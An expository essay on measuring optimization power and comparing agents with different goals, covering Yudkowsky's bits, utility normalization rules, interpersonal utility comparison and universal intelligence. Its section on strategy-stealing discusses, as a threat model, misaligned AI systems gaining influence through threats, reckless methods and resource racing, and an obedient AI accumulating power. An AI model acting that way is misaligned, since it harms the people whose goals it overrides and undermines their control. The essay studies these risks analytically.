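The score depends heavily on what the baseline leaves out. If the baseline is a world in which nobody built the machine, the perfect world is extremely unlikely and the score is very large. If the machine exists and somebody presses a button at random, the probability is 1/2 and the right choice is worth 1 bit. The larger score includes the work of whoever built the machine. The smaller one covers only the choice between buttons, so it is the better measure of how much the person contributed.

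Another commenter, Garrett Baker, thought any measure based on probabilities was suspect, because learning how an agent works makes its success less surprising. He argued that to an observer with complete knowledge, nothing would count as an optimizer. Altair answered that the measure is deliberately relative to a prior belief that *no* optimization is going on. An observer who knows all about the agent can still ask how surprising the result would have been without the agent.

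Suppose you believe that a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without a robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't change the score, but becoming more confident that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy raises it. If you learn instead that a housemate would have tidied up with a probability of 1/2, the score falls to 1 bit. In principle, you can estimate the chance of a tidy room without the robot by setting up the same messy room many times and recording what happens.

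Altair's reply answers the objection that the score vanishes with knowledge. It doesn't provide a single correct baseline, and he didn't claim it would. The commenter who wrote about buttons believed that finding the default distribution was "the entire problem", since knowing that tacos are rarer in deserts already means knowing what makes a task hard. Experiments can supply most of that knowledge for a robot that can go into a thousand identical rooms, but not for a government, because nobody can rerun a country's last ten years without it.

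### Where rankings run out

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough to compare gambles. For example, the order doesn't determine whether an agent with an even chance of the best and third-best outcomes did better than one with a 99% chance of the second-best and a 1% chance of the fourth-best.

Comparing agents by their average bits treats bits as if they were utilities, but the agents may not value the outcomes in those proportions. Four equally likely outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits, from best to worst, so the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the best two outcomes are nearly as good as each other and the other two are terrible, anyone would still prefer the second agent's results.

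MacDermott and his co-author found a small example where this goes wrong. Three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and the baseline gives each a probability of 1/3. Reaching them counts as 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits of optimization, respectively. The table compares three ways of acting.

| Action | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| **Get the middle outcome for certain** | 3 | 0.58 |
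| **Do nothing** | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| **Take an even gamble on the best and worst** | 2 | 0.79 |

The two columns rank the actions in opposite orders. An agent that takes the gamble gets a higher score than if it had done nothing, even though it leaves itself worse off.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem and suggested that, if the utility function is known, an observer could rank plans by expected utility and measure what fraction of all possible plans are at least as good as the chosen one. If the only plans are the three certain outcomes and the even gamble, and all four are equally likely, the certain middle outcome scores 1 bit and the gamble 0.42, which is the right order. But the scores now depend on a list of plans, which has the same problems as a list of outcomes. If the list includes every possible mixture of the three outcomes and spreads probability evenly over them, the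 plan that guarantees the best outcome has a baseline probability of zero and so scores infinitely many bits.

A ranking also doesn't determine when to measure. A garden may be in full bloom in June and bare in December. Because a ranking gives no numbers to average, the observer can pick a date or use the garden's best, worst or median state. Using the best state favours a gardener who aims for one perfect week, and using the worst favours one who mainly prevents decline.

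### Adding utilities

The obvious remedy is to use utilities, but a sensible score must not depend on their zero point or unit, since both are arbitrary. In 2012 Altair tried dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by the size of expected utility. This cancels the unit but not the zero point. For example, a rise from 2 to 3 is a gain of 50%, but adding 10 to every utility turns it into a rise from 12 to 13, a gain of about 8%.

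MacDermott and his co-author tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. Instead of the share of baseline *probability* on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, they took the share of baseline expected *utility* above the worst. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so achieving it is worth −log₂(4/7) = 0.81 bits. The trouble is that impossible outcomes affect the result. If someone adds an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening, the best outcome's share becomes 1,004/3,007 and its score rises to 1.58. (The post describes the score as falling toward zero in such cases, but by its own definition the score approaches Yudkowsky's original bits.)

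John Wentworth connected utility with bits in a different way in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). Efficient codes give short descriptions to likely things, as Morse code does with a single dot for the letter "e". Wentworth turns a utility function into an imaginary probability distribution in which better outcomes are more likely, then uses the efficient code for that distribution. If each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, utilities of 0, 3 and 4 become probabilities of 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and descriptions of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the expected length of the world's description in this code. For a builder who wants a house, for example, the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain one.

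These bits can't measure power, because they are the original utilities with the sign flipped and the zero point shifted. Doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits that any improvement saves. Wentworth noted this free scale factor, but he was looking for a better account of what it means to have a goal, not a measure of how well an agent achieves one.

### Six conditions

Later in 2023, MacDermott and his co-author stopped trying formulas one at a time and listed what a good one should do. It should take the baseline, the distribution over outcomes that an action produces and a utility function, and return a score that satisfies six conditions:

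1. Small changes in any of the three inputs don't make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all the utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If an agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities.

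Yudkowsky's average bits satisfy conditions 2, 3 and 6 but fail the others. In the case with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits. If the middle outcome's utility gradually rises to 4, that score stays at 1.58 until the two outcomes are equally good, then drops to 0.58.

The two also wanted the measure to be "interesting", meaning that it should reveal something expected utility doesn't. They proved (Proposition 1) that the six conditions practically rule this out. Any measure that satisfies all six is just expected utility, shifted so that the baseline scores 0 and expressed in a unit chosen by some rule.

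The proof is short. By condition 6, an action's score must be the average of fixed scores for its outcomes. By condition 5, those fixed scores must rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that two sets of numbers can do this only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Condition 4 fixes the constant, and only the multiple is left to choose:

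score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline) / unit.

The unit must grow and shrink with the utilities to satisfy condition 2. It could be the gap in utility between two chosen outcomes, though the formula breaks down if they happen to be equally good. A commenter on the earlier post had already suggested two other units. One was the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, and the other was the distance from the baseline average to the best outcome. This is how they score the same two actions:

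| Unit | Middle outcome for certain | Even gamble on best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| **Best minus worst (4)** | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| **Standard deviation (1.70)** | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| **Best minus baseline average (1.67)** | 0.40 | −0.20 |

All three put the actions in the right order and give the harmful gamble a negative score. The unit hardly matters for one agent with one goal, but it matters a great deal when someone compares the scores of two agents with different goals.

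One reader questioned conditions 4 and 5. If someone wants as much income as possible, and a menial job pays better than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, the reader saw no reason why the robbery should take less optimization power, since it is harder to pull off. A possible answer is that only useful effort should count. The disagreement is about which quantity to measure. Yudkowsky's bits measure how unlikely a result was, while the six conditions require a measure of how much the agent gained.

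### Least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that satisfies the first five conditions but not the sixth. It starts with how much an action disturbs the baseline, for better or worse. The agent then gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have produced at least the same expected utility.

The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If the baseline gives outcome *i* a probability *p*ᵢ and the new distribution gives it *q*ᵢ, the divergence is

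D(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

D(*p*, *q*) is zero when the two distributions are the same and increases as they become more different. The action's score is the lowest D(*p*, *q*) among all distributions *q* that are at least as good for the agent as the action.

In the running example, the action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. The way to reach 3 with the least disturbance is to leave the middle outcome's probability at 1/3, lower the worst outcome's from 1/3 to 1/6, and raise the best outcome's from 1/3 to 1/2. The disturbance is 1/3 × log₂ 2 + 1/3 × log₂(2/3) = 0.14 bits, which is the action's score, compared with 0.58 under Yudkowsky's measure.

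Actions that make things worse need a separate rule. MacDermott and his co-author proposed scoring them as the negative of the smallest disturbance that would bring the agent back to the baseline's expected utility. The even gamble has an expected utility of 2, and the baseline's is 2.33. Moving the gamble's odds from 6 in 12 to 7 in 12 is enough to make up the difference, so the gamble scores −0.02 bits.

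Without condition 6, single outcomes no longer have scores that can be averaged. If an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to secure the middle outcome or do nothing, the average of the scores for the two actions is 0.07 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives 0.03. Gains also take more bits near the top. Certainty of the best outcome scores infinitely many bits, because this form of the divergence is infinite whenever the new distribution gives zero probability to something that is possible under the baseline. Swapping *p* and *q* in the formula would give log₂ 3 = 1.58, the same as Yudkowsky's measure. MacDermott and his co-author said that other notions of disturbance were possible.

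For one agent with a fixed goal and baseline, Garrabrant's score always ranks actions in the same order as expected utility. Unlike expected utility, it has a unit that doesn't depend on the agent's utility scale, and it gives more weight to gains that require a larger departure from the baseline. Someone still has to choose the baseline. MacDermott and his co-author also left open how to combine scores over a series of actions. Ideally, the scores for independent achievements would add up, as they do under Yudkowsky's formula.

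### Newer proposals

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores an agent by how well a utility function predicts its actions, rather than by how unlikely its results are. For a given utility function, the paper models how agents at every level of competence would behave, adding as few other assumptions as possible. The score is based on how much more accurately these models predict the agent's choices than uniform random guessing does.

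Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among eight options and always takes the one that is best by its utility function. Identifying each choice takes 3 bits with random guessing and none with a perfect model, so the score is 3 bits per choice. Pressing the button for a perfect world can't score more than 1 bit, since there were only two buttons. This removes the objection about enormous scores, but the score no longer depends on how much the agent changes the world. An emperor and a pawnbroker who choose equally predictably among the same number of options get the same score. The score also depends on which options are listed, as it depended before on which outcomes were listed, because random guessing gives each listed option equal probability.

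*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) returns to measuring outcomes. It proposes "rare-valid lift", the proportional rise a system causes in the probability of futures that are valid but would be rare without it. Validity depends on the field, and may mean that an organism survives or that a text makes sense. If these futures have probability δ without the system and *P* with it, the lift is (*P* − δ)/δ.

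A robot that always tidies the room raises the probability from 1/2,048 to 1, so its lift is 2,047. Adding 1 and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 11 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score. If the robot succeeds only half the time, Yudkowsky's average falls to 5.5 bits, but the lift is 1,023, which converts to 10 bits. Lift penalizes failure much less, so it would be a poor guide for choosing between robots when a failure does serious harm.

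Chattopadhyay also proves that a high lift requires a good internal model. If a system's model identifies a share Φ of the rare valid futures, and the system can multiply the probability of those it identifies by at most α, its lift is at most (α − 1)Φ. For example, if α is 101 and Φ is 0.2, the lift is at most 20. The theorem assumes that the system can't make the futures it has missed more likely, which rules out lucky side effects.

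The paper presents lift as a universal scale for passive matter, simple controllers, language models and human writers. But a score on this scale depends on the chosen baseline, the rule for validity and the level of detail. For text it also depends on length, since a long passage is much less likely to make sense by chance than a short one. The validity rule judges outcomes by an observer's standard instead of the agent's own preferences. A saboteur who reliably crashes a factory's computers would score nothing if the observer counted only working computers as valid, however skilfully he got what he wanted.

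Some theorists avoid measurement by treating power as an input. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an optimizer by a number *k*. At *k* = 0 the initial distribution over states doesn't change, and as *k* goes to infinity the expected value of the optimizer's target approaches its maximum. The paper allows for different ways of concentrating probability, so equal values of *k* needn't mean equal power. One optimizer might take the best of *k* + 1 random draws, and another might multiply each outcome's probability by 2^(*k* × utility), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With the utilities 0, 3 and 4 again, and *k* = 1 for both, the expected utility is 3.22 for the best of two draws and 3.52 for the reweighted distribution.

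## Comparing agents that want different things

Yudkowsky's formula for measuring optimization power in bits uses only a baseline and each agent's own ranking of outcomes, so it seems well suited to comparing agents with different goals. However, problems arise when two agents are scored on the same outcome.

### One outcome, two scores

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and A brings about its second best, scoring 2 bits. B does nothing, but if it ranks the outcomes the same way, it also scores 2 bits. If B ranks them in reverse, the outcome is its second worst. Seven of the eight outcomes are at least that good for B, so it still scores −log₂(7/8) ≈ 0.19 bits.

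The sleeper, B, gets credit because both agents share a baseline in which nobody acts. If B's baseline is instead what would have happened without B, the outcome has probability 1, because A would still have produced it, and B correctly scores 0. But separate baselines fail when each agent would have produced the outcome without the other. Removing either one leaves the outcome certain, so both score 0.

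The scores of opponents don't add up to a constant either:

| Outcome, by A's ranking | A's bits | Bits for B, who ranks in reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Second** | 2 | 0.19 | 2.19 |
| **Third** | 1.42 | 0.42 | 1.83 |
| **Fourth** | 1 | 0.68 | 1.68 |

The other four outcomes mirror these. Measuring in bits can therefore make a deal look good for both agents in a pure conflict, even when one of them would refuse it. A coin toss between A's best outcome and B's best gives each agent 1.5 bits on average, more than either gets from the fourth outcome. But if A's utilities run evenly from 7 down to 0, A would refuse the toss, because it has an expected utility of 3.5 for A and the fourth outcome has a utility of 4.

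Agents also score more bits when their tastes are hard to satisfy. For example, the baseline at a restaurant with 64 dishes could be a waiter who picks one at random. One diner likes only one dish, and another likes 32 of them equally. If both order something they like, the fussy diner scores 6 bits and the other scores 1. The easily pleased diner can never score more than 1 bit, however good she is at ordering.

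To say which agent got more of what it wanted, we need a normalization, a rule that fixes the zero point and unit of each agent's utility function. If we measure gains from a baseline, the zero points cancel and we only have to choose the units. Economists call the problem of making such comparisons interpersonal comparison of utility.

### Can anyone compare two people's utility?

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound matters less to a person the more pounds they have, so moving money from rich to poor should raise total utility, provided it doesn't reduce production. Robbins objected that the premise compares how much different pounds matter to the same person, while the conclusion compares how much they matter to two different people.

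Robbins argued that observers who disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another can settle the question by asking A or watching what A chooses. Neither method can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, and examining their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins still thought it convenient for a democracy to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, but he regarded the assumption as a convention that no science could prove. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a later reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he described the practical implications of their disagreement as very slender.

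In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, John Harsanyi (2008) describes a man with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi distinguishes between comparing utility levels, which tells the man which friend is better off, and comparing utility differences, which tells him which friend would gain more from the ticket. One comparison may be possible without the other. If optimization power is measured as a gain over a baseline, comparing it between agents requires only comparing differences.

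Harsanyi replied to Robbins that differences between people's utilities have causes. Let *R* stand for everything about a person that shapes their tastes, such as genes, education and experience. Then a single function *V*(resources, *R*), the same for everybody, gives the utility any person would get from any set of resources. We know little about *V*, so our estimates will often be wrong, particularly for people from very different backgrounds, but even a mistaken comparison is meaningful. Harsanyi admitted that we may be unable to settle some cases, such as whether the admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they say.

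This is a good reply for people, since they have similar brains and bodies. It is much weaker for comparing a person, a company and a chess program, because they may have no common psychology for *V* to describe. Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses a unit borrowed from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This unit has the same weakness, because a program can pursue a goal without feeling happiness.

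Amartya Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which utilities are either fully comparable or not comparable at all. His example of partial comparability was the burning of Rome. Someone can be sure that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how many units of Nero's pleasure equal one unit of another Roman's distress.

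### An example where the ranking reverses

Most proposed rules divide an agent's gain over its baseline average by a unit, as does the formula that follows from MacDermott and his co-author's six conditions. These rules take the unit from the agent's own utility function.

The range rule uses the difference in utility between the agent's worst and best outcomes. Economists also call it the zero-one rule, because it sets everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. The variance rule uses the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which is √(Σ *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *m*)²), where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*, *u*ᵢ is its utility and *m* is the baseline average.

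Rank-based rules, such as bits and the Borda score, discard the utilities and use only the order. The Borda score is the number of outcomes that the agent ranks below the one it got. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, describe Borda scores as a way of "smarting up" a bare ranking so that it can be compared with richer information, and consider the step arbitrary. One reason is that adding a new outcome to the middle of a ranking widens the gap in scores between the outcomes above it and those below it, even though the agent feels the same about the old outcomes. The alternative is to "dumb down" the richer scale to a ranking, which discards information we have. An evaluator has to do one or the other when only one agent's choices between gambles are on record.

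These rules can disagree about a very simple case. Take five equally likely outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's utility** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **B's utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Outcome 5 happens, which is the best result for both agents. A gains 0.5 over its baseline average of 0.5, and B gains 0.6 over its baseline average of 0.4. A's standard deviation is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 and B's is √0.24 ≈ 0.49.

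| Rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit: best minus worst (range)** | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| **Unit: average minus worst** | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
| **Unit: best minus average** | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| **Unit: standard deviation** | 1.58 | 1.22 | A |
| **Unit: average distance from the median** | 2.50 | 1.50 | A |
| **Unit: average gap between two different outcomes** | 1.25 | 1.00 | A |
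| **Borda score** | 4 | 3 | A |
| **Bits** | 2.32 | 1.32 | A |

Every row uses the same agents, outcome and baseline. B's utility is always at one extreme or the other, so its typical variation is large compared with its range. A's utility is usually in the middle and rarely reaches the top. Normalization settles the unit but doesn't solve the bystander problem, because nothing in the table depends on who brought about outcome 5.

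### The case for variance

Sen argued against the range rule by pointing out that other rules also treat everyone alike, which was the reason people had given for calling the range rule fair. One such rule sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and the sum of their utilities at 1. When everyone has the same number of outcomes, this amounts to using the average minus the worst as the unit. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli made a similar complaint using a rule based on the best and the average.

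In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue that the choice of rule isn't arbitrary. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to weigh the theories' verdicts against each other, but the mathematics is the same for comparing two people. They judge a rule by whether it gives theories "equal say", meaning that two theories the person finds equally plausible have equal influence on what she does.

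Two of the rules, best minus average and average minus worst, fail a simple test of fairness. Suppose one theory rates five options 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another rates them 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each set of ratings is the other turned upside down, so a fair rule should give both theories the same unit. Best minus average gives units of 0.2 and 0.8, which makes the first theory's preferences count four times as much as the second's. Average minus worst gives units of 0.8 and 0.2, which favors the second theory by the same factor. The range and the standard deviation each give the two theories the same unit.

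They argue against the range rule with the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian theory is bounded, with ten billion happy lives as its best possible result and ten billion lives of agony as its worst. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. The range rule treats a lie under the absolutist theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth even though she is only 1% confident in the absolutist theory. Like B, the absolutist theory places every option at one of two extremes, while the utilitarian theory is more like A, with most options close together and a few far from the rest.

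They also give two formal arguments. The simpler one treats a utility function over *n* outcomes as a point in *n*-dimensional space. An agent who is indifferent between all the outcomes has no influence on any decision and lies on the diagonal, where every coordinate is equal. So an agent's influence is its distance from the diagonal. For example, utilities of 4 and 1 are 2.12 from the nearest point on the diagonal, (2.5, 2.5), while utilities of 3 and 4 are only 0.71 from (3.5, 3.5). Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. But the choice of rule depends on the choice of distance. Adding up the differences along each axis gives the average distance from the median, and taking only the largest difference gives the range.

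Their other argument comes from voting theory and defines equal say by what happens when a theory gets slightly more weight in a decision. If equal say means that the extra weight is equally likely to change the result for each theory, the right unit is the average gap between two options. If it means that the expected improvement is equal by each theory's own standard, the right unit is the standard deviation. They tentatively prefer variance because both arguments lead to it in the form they consider most natural. A collaborator on the work was less satisfied, writing in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled rule had in a certain sense failed.

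Even if the arguments succeed, equal say is an aim for people making a decision together, and it isn't obviously relevant to how strongly somebody has already steered events. Variance does have a practical advantage for measuring that, because impossible outcomes don't affect it. They do affect the range. Adding an impossible outcome that B would rate at −5 cuts B's gain from 0.6 to 0.1 of its range. Restricting the range to possible outcomes doesn't help much, since an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance widens it just as much.

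To use any rule in the table, we must also decide which situations to include. We could fix the unit separately for each choice an agent faces, or once over everything it might ever face. Fixing it separately is much easier, but assumes that every choice matters equally to everyone. If two people share a menu, and the worst dish is bland for one and deadly for the other, the range rule gives that dish a 0 for both of them. Separate units can also produce cycles. Suppose three agents rank three options X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. In a choice between two options, the range rule gives each agent's favourite 1 and the other 0, which amounts to a majority vote. X then beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every statistical rule of this kind can produce cycles when applied choice by choice. They therefore prefer to fix the unit once, although they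 concede that hardly anyone could do so exactly.

### Conventions and safe comparisons

Despite the reversal, "A did better than B" can still mean something when A and B have different goals, because a convention can be useful if its purpose is clear. An arbitrator who has promised two heirs equal influence over how a house's contents are divided has a reason to use variance. An investigator who suspects that someone arranged an unlikely result should look at bits. In the example, B covered a larger share of the distance between its worst and best outcomes, and A got a result that was rarer by A's own standard. Both statements are true, and they conflict only if each is shortened to "did better".

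People may also adopt a unit for fairness when they believe the real quantities differ. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention the "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would outweigh everyone else's in any sum. A committee could scale those preferences down without denying how strong they are. That would be a poor way to measure them, so a fair unit for voting can be a bad unit for prediction. (A currency that both agents value at a constant rate would supply a unit directly, but many agents have no such thing in common.)

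We can make some comparisons without any convention. If A ends up above its baseline average and B below its own, A's score is positive and B's is negative in any positive units. Outcome 4 in the example is almost as clear. A gets 0.5, which is its baseline average, and B gains 0.6, so B ranks first under every rule that uses a unit. B also ranks first in bits, with 1.32 to A's 0.32.

Comparison is also safe when two utility functions have the same shape. Suppose B has the same utilities as A (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1) but assigns them to different outcomes. Every rule in the table then gives both agents the same unit, so the agent with the higher number ranks first under all of them. The result may not matter more to that agent, though, because agents whose utility functions have the same shape can care about their outcomes to very different degrees.

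Sen's middle ground covers many of the remaining cases. If one unit of B's utility is worth *k* units of A's, then A is ahead at outcome 5 when 0.5 is greater than 0.6*k*, or when *k* is below 0.83. The range rule sets *k* at 1 and the variance rule sets it at 0.65. Someone who is confident that *k* is between 0.5 and 0.8 can rank A first without choosing an exact value, but if they will only say that it is between 0.5 and 1, they should leave the two agents unranked.

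### Stealing strategies

We could also compare the resources agents acquire instead of their utilities. Money, land and computing power help with many different goals. If equal resources gave agents equal influence whatever their goals, we could compare a painter and a general by their resources alone.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) states a version of this idea for a world where some AI systems have goals that conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used.

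If the assumption holds, an AI with 1% of the world's resources isn't much of a threat. The people who control the other 99% can divide into 99 groups of the AI's size, each as effective as the AI, and by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

He then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. In several of them the goal itself provides an advantage:

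- **Threats.** Agents with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy the threat, because it wants the world to survive.
- **Recklessness.** An agent that doesn't mind a risk of catastrophe can use productive but dangerous methods that others must avoid.
- **Spending.** If the AI puts everything into influencing the future and people put in only a tenth of what they have, the AI supplies 1 part in 10.9 of the total effort, or about 9% instead of 1%.
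- **Building the AI.** If engineers can build powerful AI systems but can't make them pursue human goals, building one is a good strategy only for someone who likes the goals it happens to have.

Christiano considers the last of these the most important. He concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. One commenter compared it to a duel in which the slower gunman plans to copy the faster one and is shot before he can draw. Another answered that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that copying after the fact works. This defends the definition, but in a contest that rewards whoever strikes first, an equally good strategy doesn't help an agent that adopts it too late.

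Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, considered a more basic failure in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* Two agents settling the galaxy, one that wants to create happy lives and one that wants to make paperclips, can behave identically until the end, when they decide what to build, so neither goal puts its agent at a disadvantage. A "locust", which wants only to consume resources as fast as possible, would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. That makes no sense for an agent that wants to do something with galaxies. Carlsmith distinguishes this from an arms race, where both sides would be better off with a treaty, because the locust would not benefit from one.

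How much this matters depends on whether settlers can defend what they hold. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at perhaps 80%, and estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Resources are a reasonable common measure of power when defence is easy, but in a race they overstate the power of anyone who wants to keep them.

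### Serving different goals equally well

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to a single system in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020). He considered a training process that takes a goal and produces an AI that pursues it, and wanted to specify when such a process serves different goals equally well. His example is an AI that does whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks, but is much better at making money than at leaving the world in a good state. Pichai wants both. He might give the AI a lot of power for the profits, and his other goals would lose out even though the AI never disobeyed him.

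The definition uses a quantilizer, a hypothetical agent that ranks the available actions by how well they serve a goal and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of them, as weighted by a baseline distribution. An AI's optimization power for that goal is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the largest fraction whose quantilizer does at least as well as the AI. (The post says "smallest", which must be a slip, since quantilizers only improve as *q* shrinks.) An AI that does as well as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 scores 3 bits. The training process is compatible with strategy-stealing if these scores have a small standard deviation across the goals people might want to give it.

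Hubinger uses bits to make easy and difficult goals comparable, on the grounds that reaching the top 1% of actions should be equally easy for any goal. This is true of random search, but equally rare results can take very different amounts of thought to find, as with subtraction and logical formulas.

Goals with ties cause a further problem, as the five-outcome example shows. Suppose each action leads to one outcome, all five outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, and the process always achieves the best possible result for whichever goal it is given. It matches a 1/5-quantilizer for A's goal and scores 2.32 bits, but because two outcomes tie for best under B's goal, it matches only a 2/5-quantilizer there and scores 1.32 bits. The standard deviation of the two scores is 0.5, so the process seems to favour A's goal even though it achieves the best possible result for both.

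Hubinger saw that flat stretches in a utility function distort the scores, and suggested admitting only goals for which a smaller *q* always gives a strictly better result. This condition rules out every goal whose best action has a nonzero baseline probability, including A's as well as B's. If that probability is 1/5, for example, every quantilizer with *q* below 1/5 takes the best action, so shrinking *q* further doesn't improve the result.

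Hubinger suggested a universal prior as the baseline, which gives simple policies more probability than complicated ones. A commenter pointed out that this gives lower scores to programs whose goals are easy to describe. Suppose two equally clever programs each have a goal written into their code, and one goal takes 10 bits to specify while the other takes 40. The second program is about 2³⁰ times less likely under the prior, which can add roughly 30 bits to its score without any difference in skill. The commenter proposed correcting for the length of the goal's description, and Hubinger agreed. Another reader wasn't sure that this was a fault, because a program with one goal built in can't serve other goals until somebody rewrites it, and the definition was meant to detect that limitation.

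## Capability measured over many goals

Scores for agents with different goals are hard to compare because each score depends on a goal. We could instead estimate how well each agent would do at many goals and average the results. The average doesn't depend on any single goal, but someone has to decide how much to weight each one.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The environment determines what earns a reward, so each environment contains a goal. For example, chess with a reward for winning is a different environment from chess with a reward for losing.

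Which agent earns more can depend on when we stop counting. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another averages 0.2 a round while exploring for 80 rounds, then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but the second catches up at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds. Legg and Hutter deal with this by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

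An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while most irregular strings have no description much shorter than themselves. An environment with 10 bits of complexity has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight.

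There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although there is a polynomial that produces the same four numbers and then 58. Under this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average.

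More intelligent agents may still fail in a particular case. Suppose a stranger offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and you get each note by saying yes. Unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no at that point and survive. That player did better in this environment without being more intelligent, which is a reason to average performance over many environments.

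Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. That ranking seems right for general intelligence, but it doesn't predict which of the two would win at chess.

AIXI has the highest possible score. This hypothetical agent considers every possible environment, weighted by simplicity, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) therefore replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. An evaluator can calculate this sum, but must choose the tasks as well as the weights.

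### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, so the formula needs a reference machine. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That hardly matters for a rough estimate of a large K, but the weights are powers of 2, so a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

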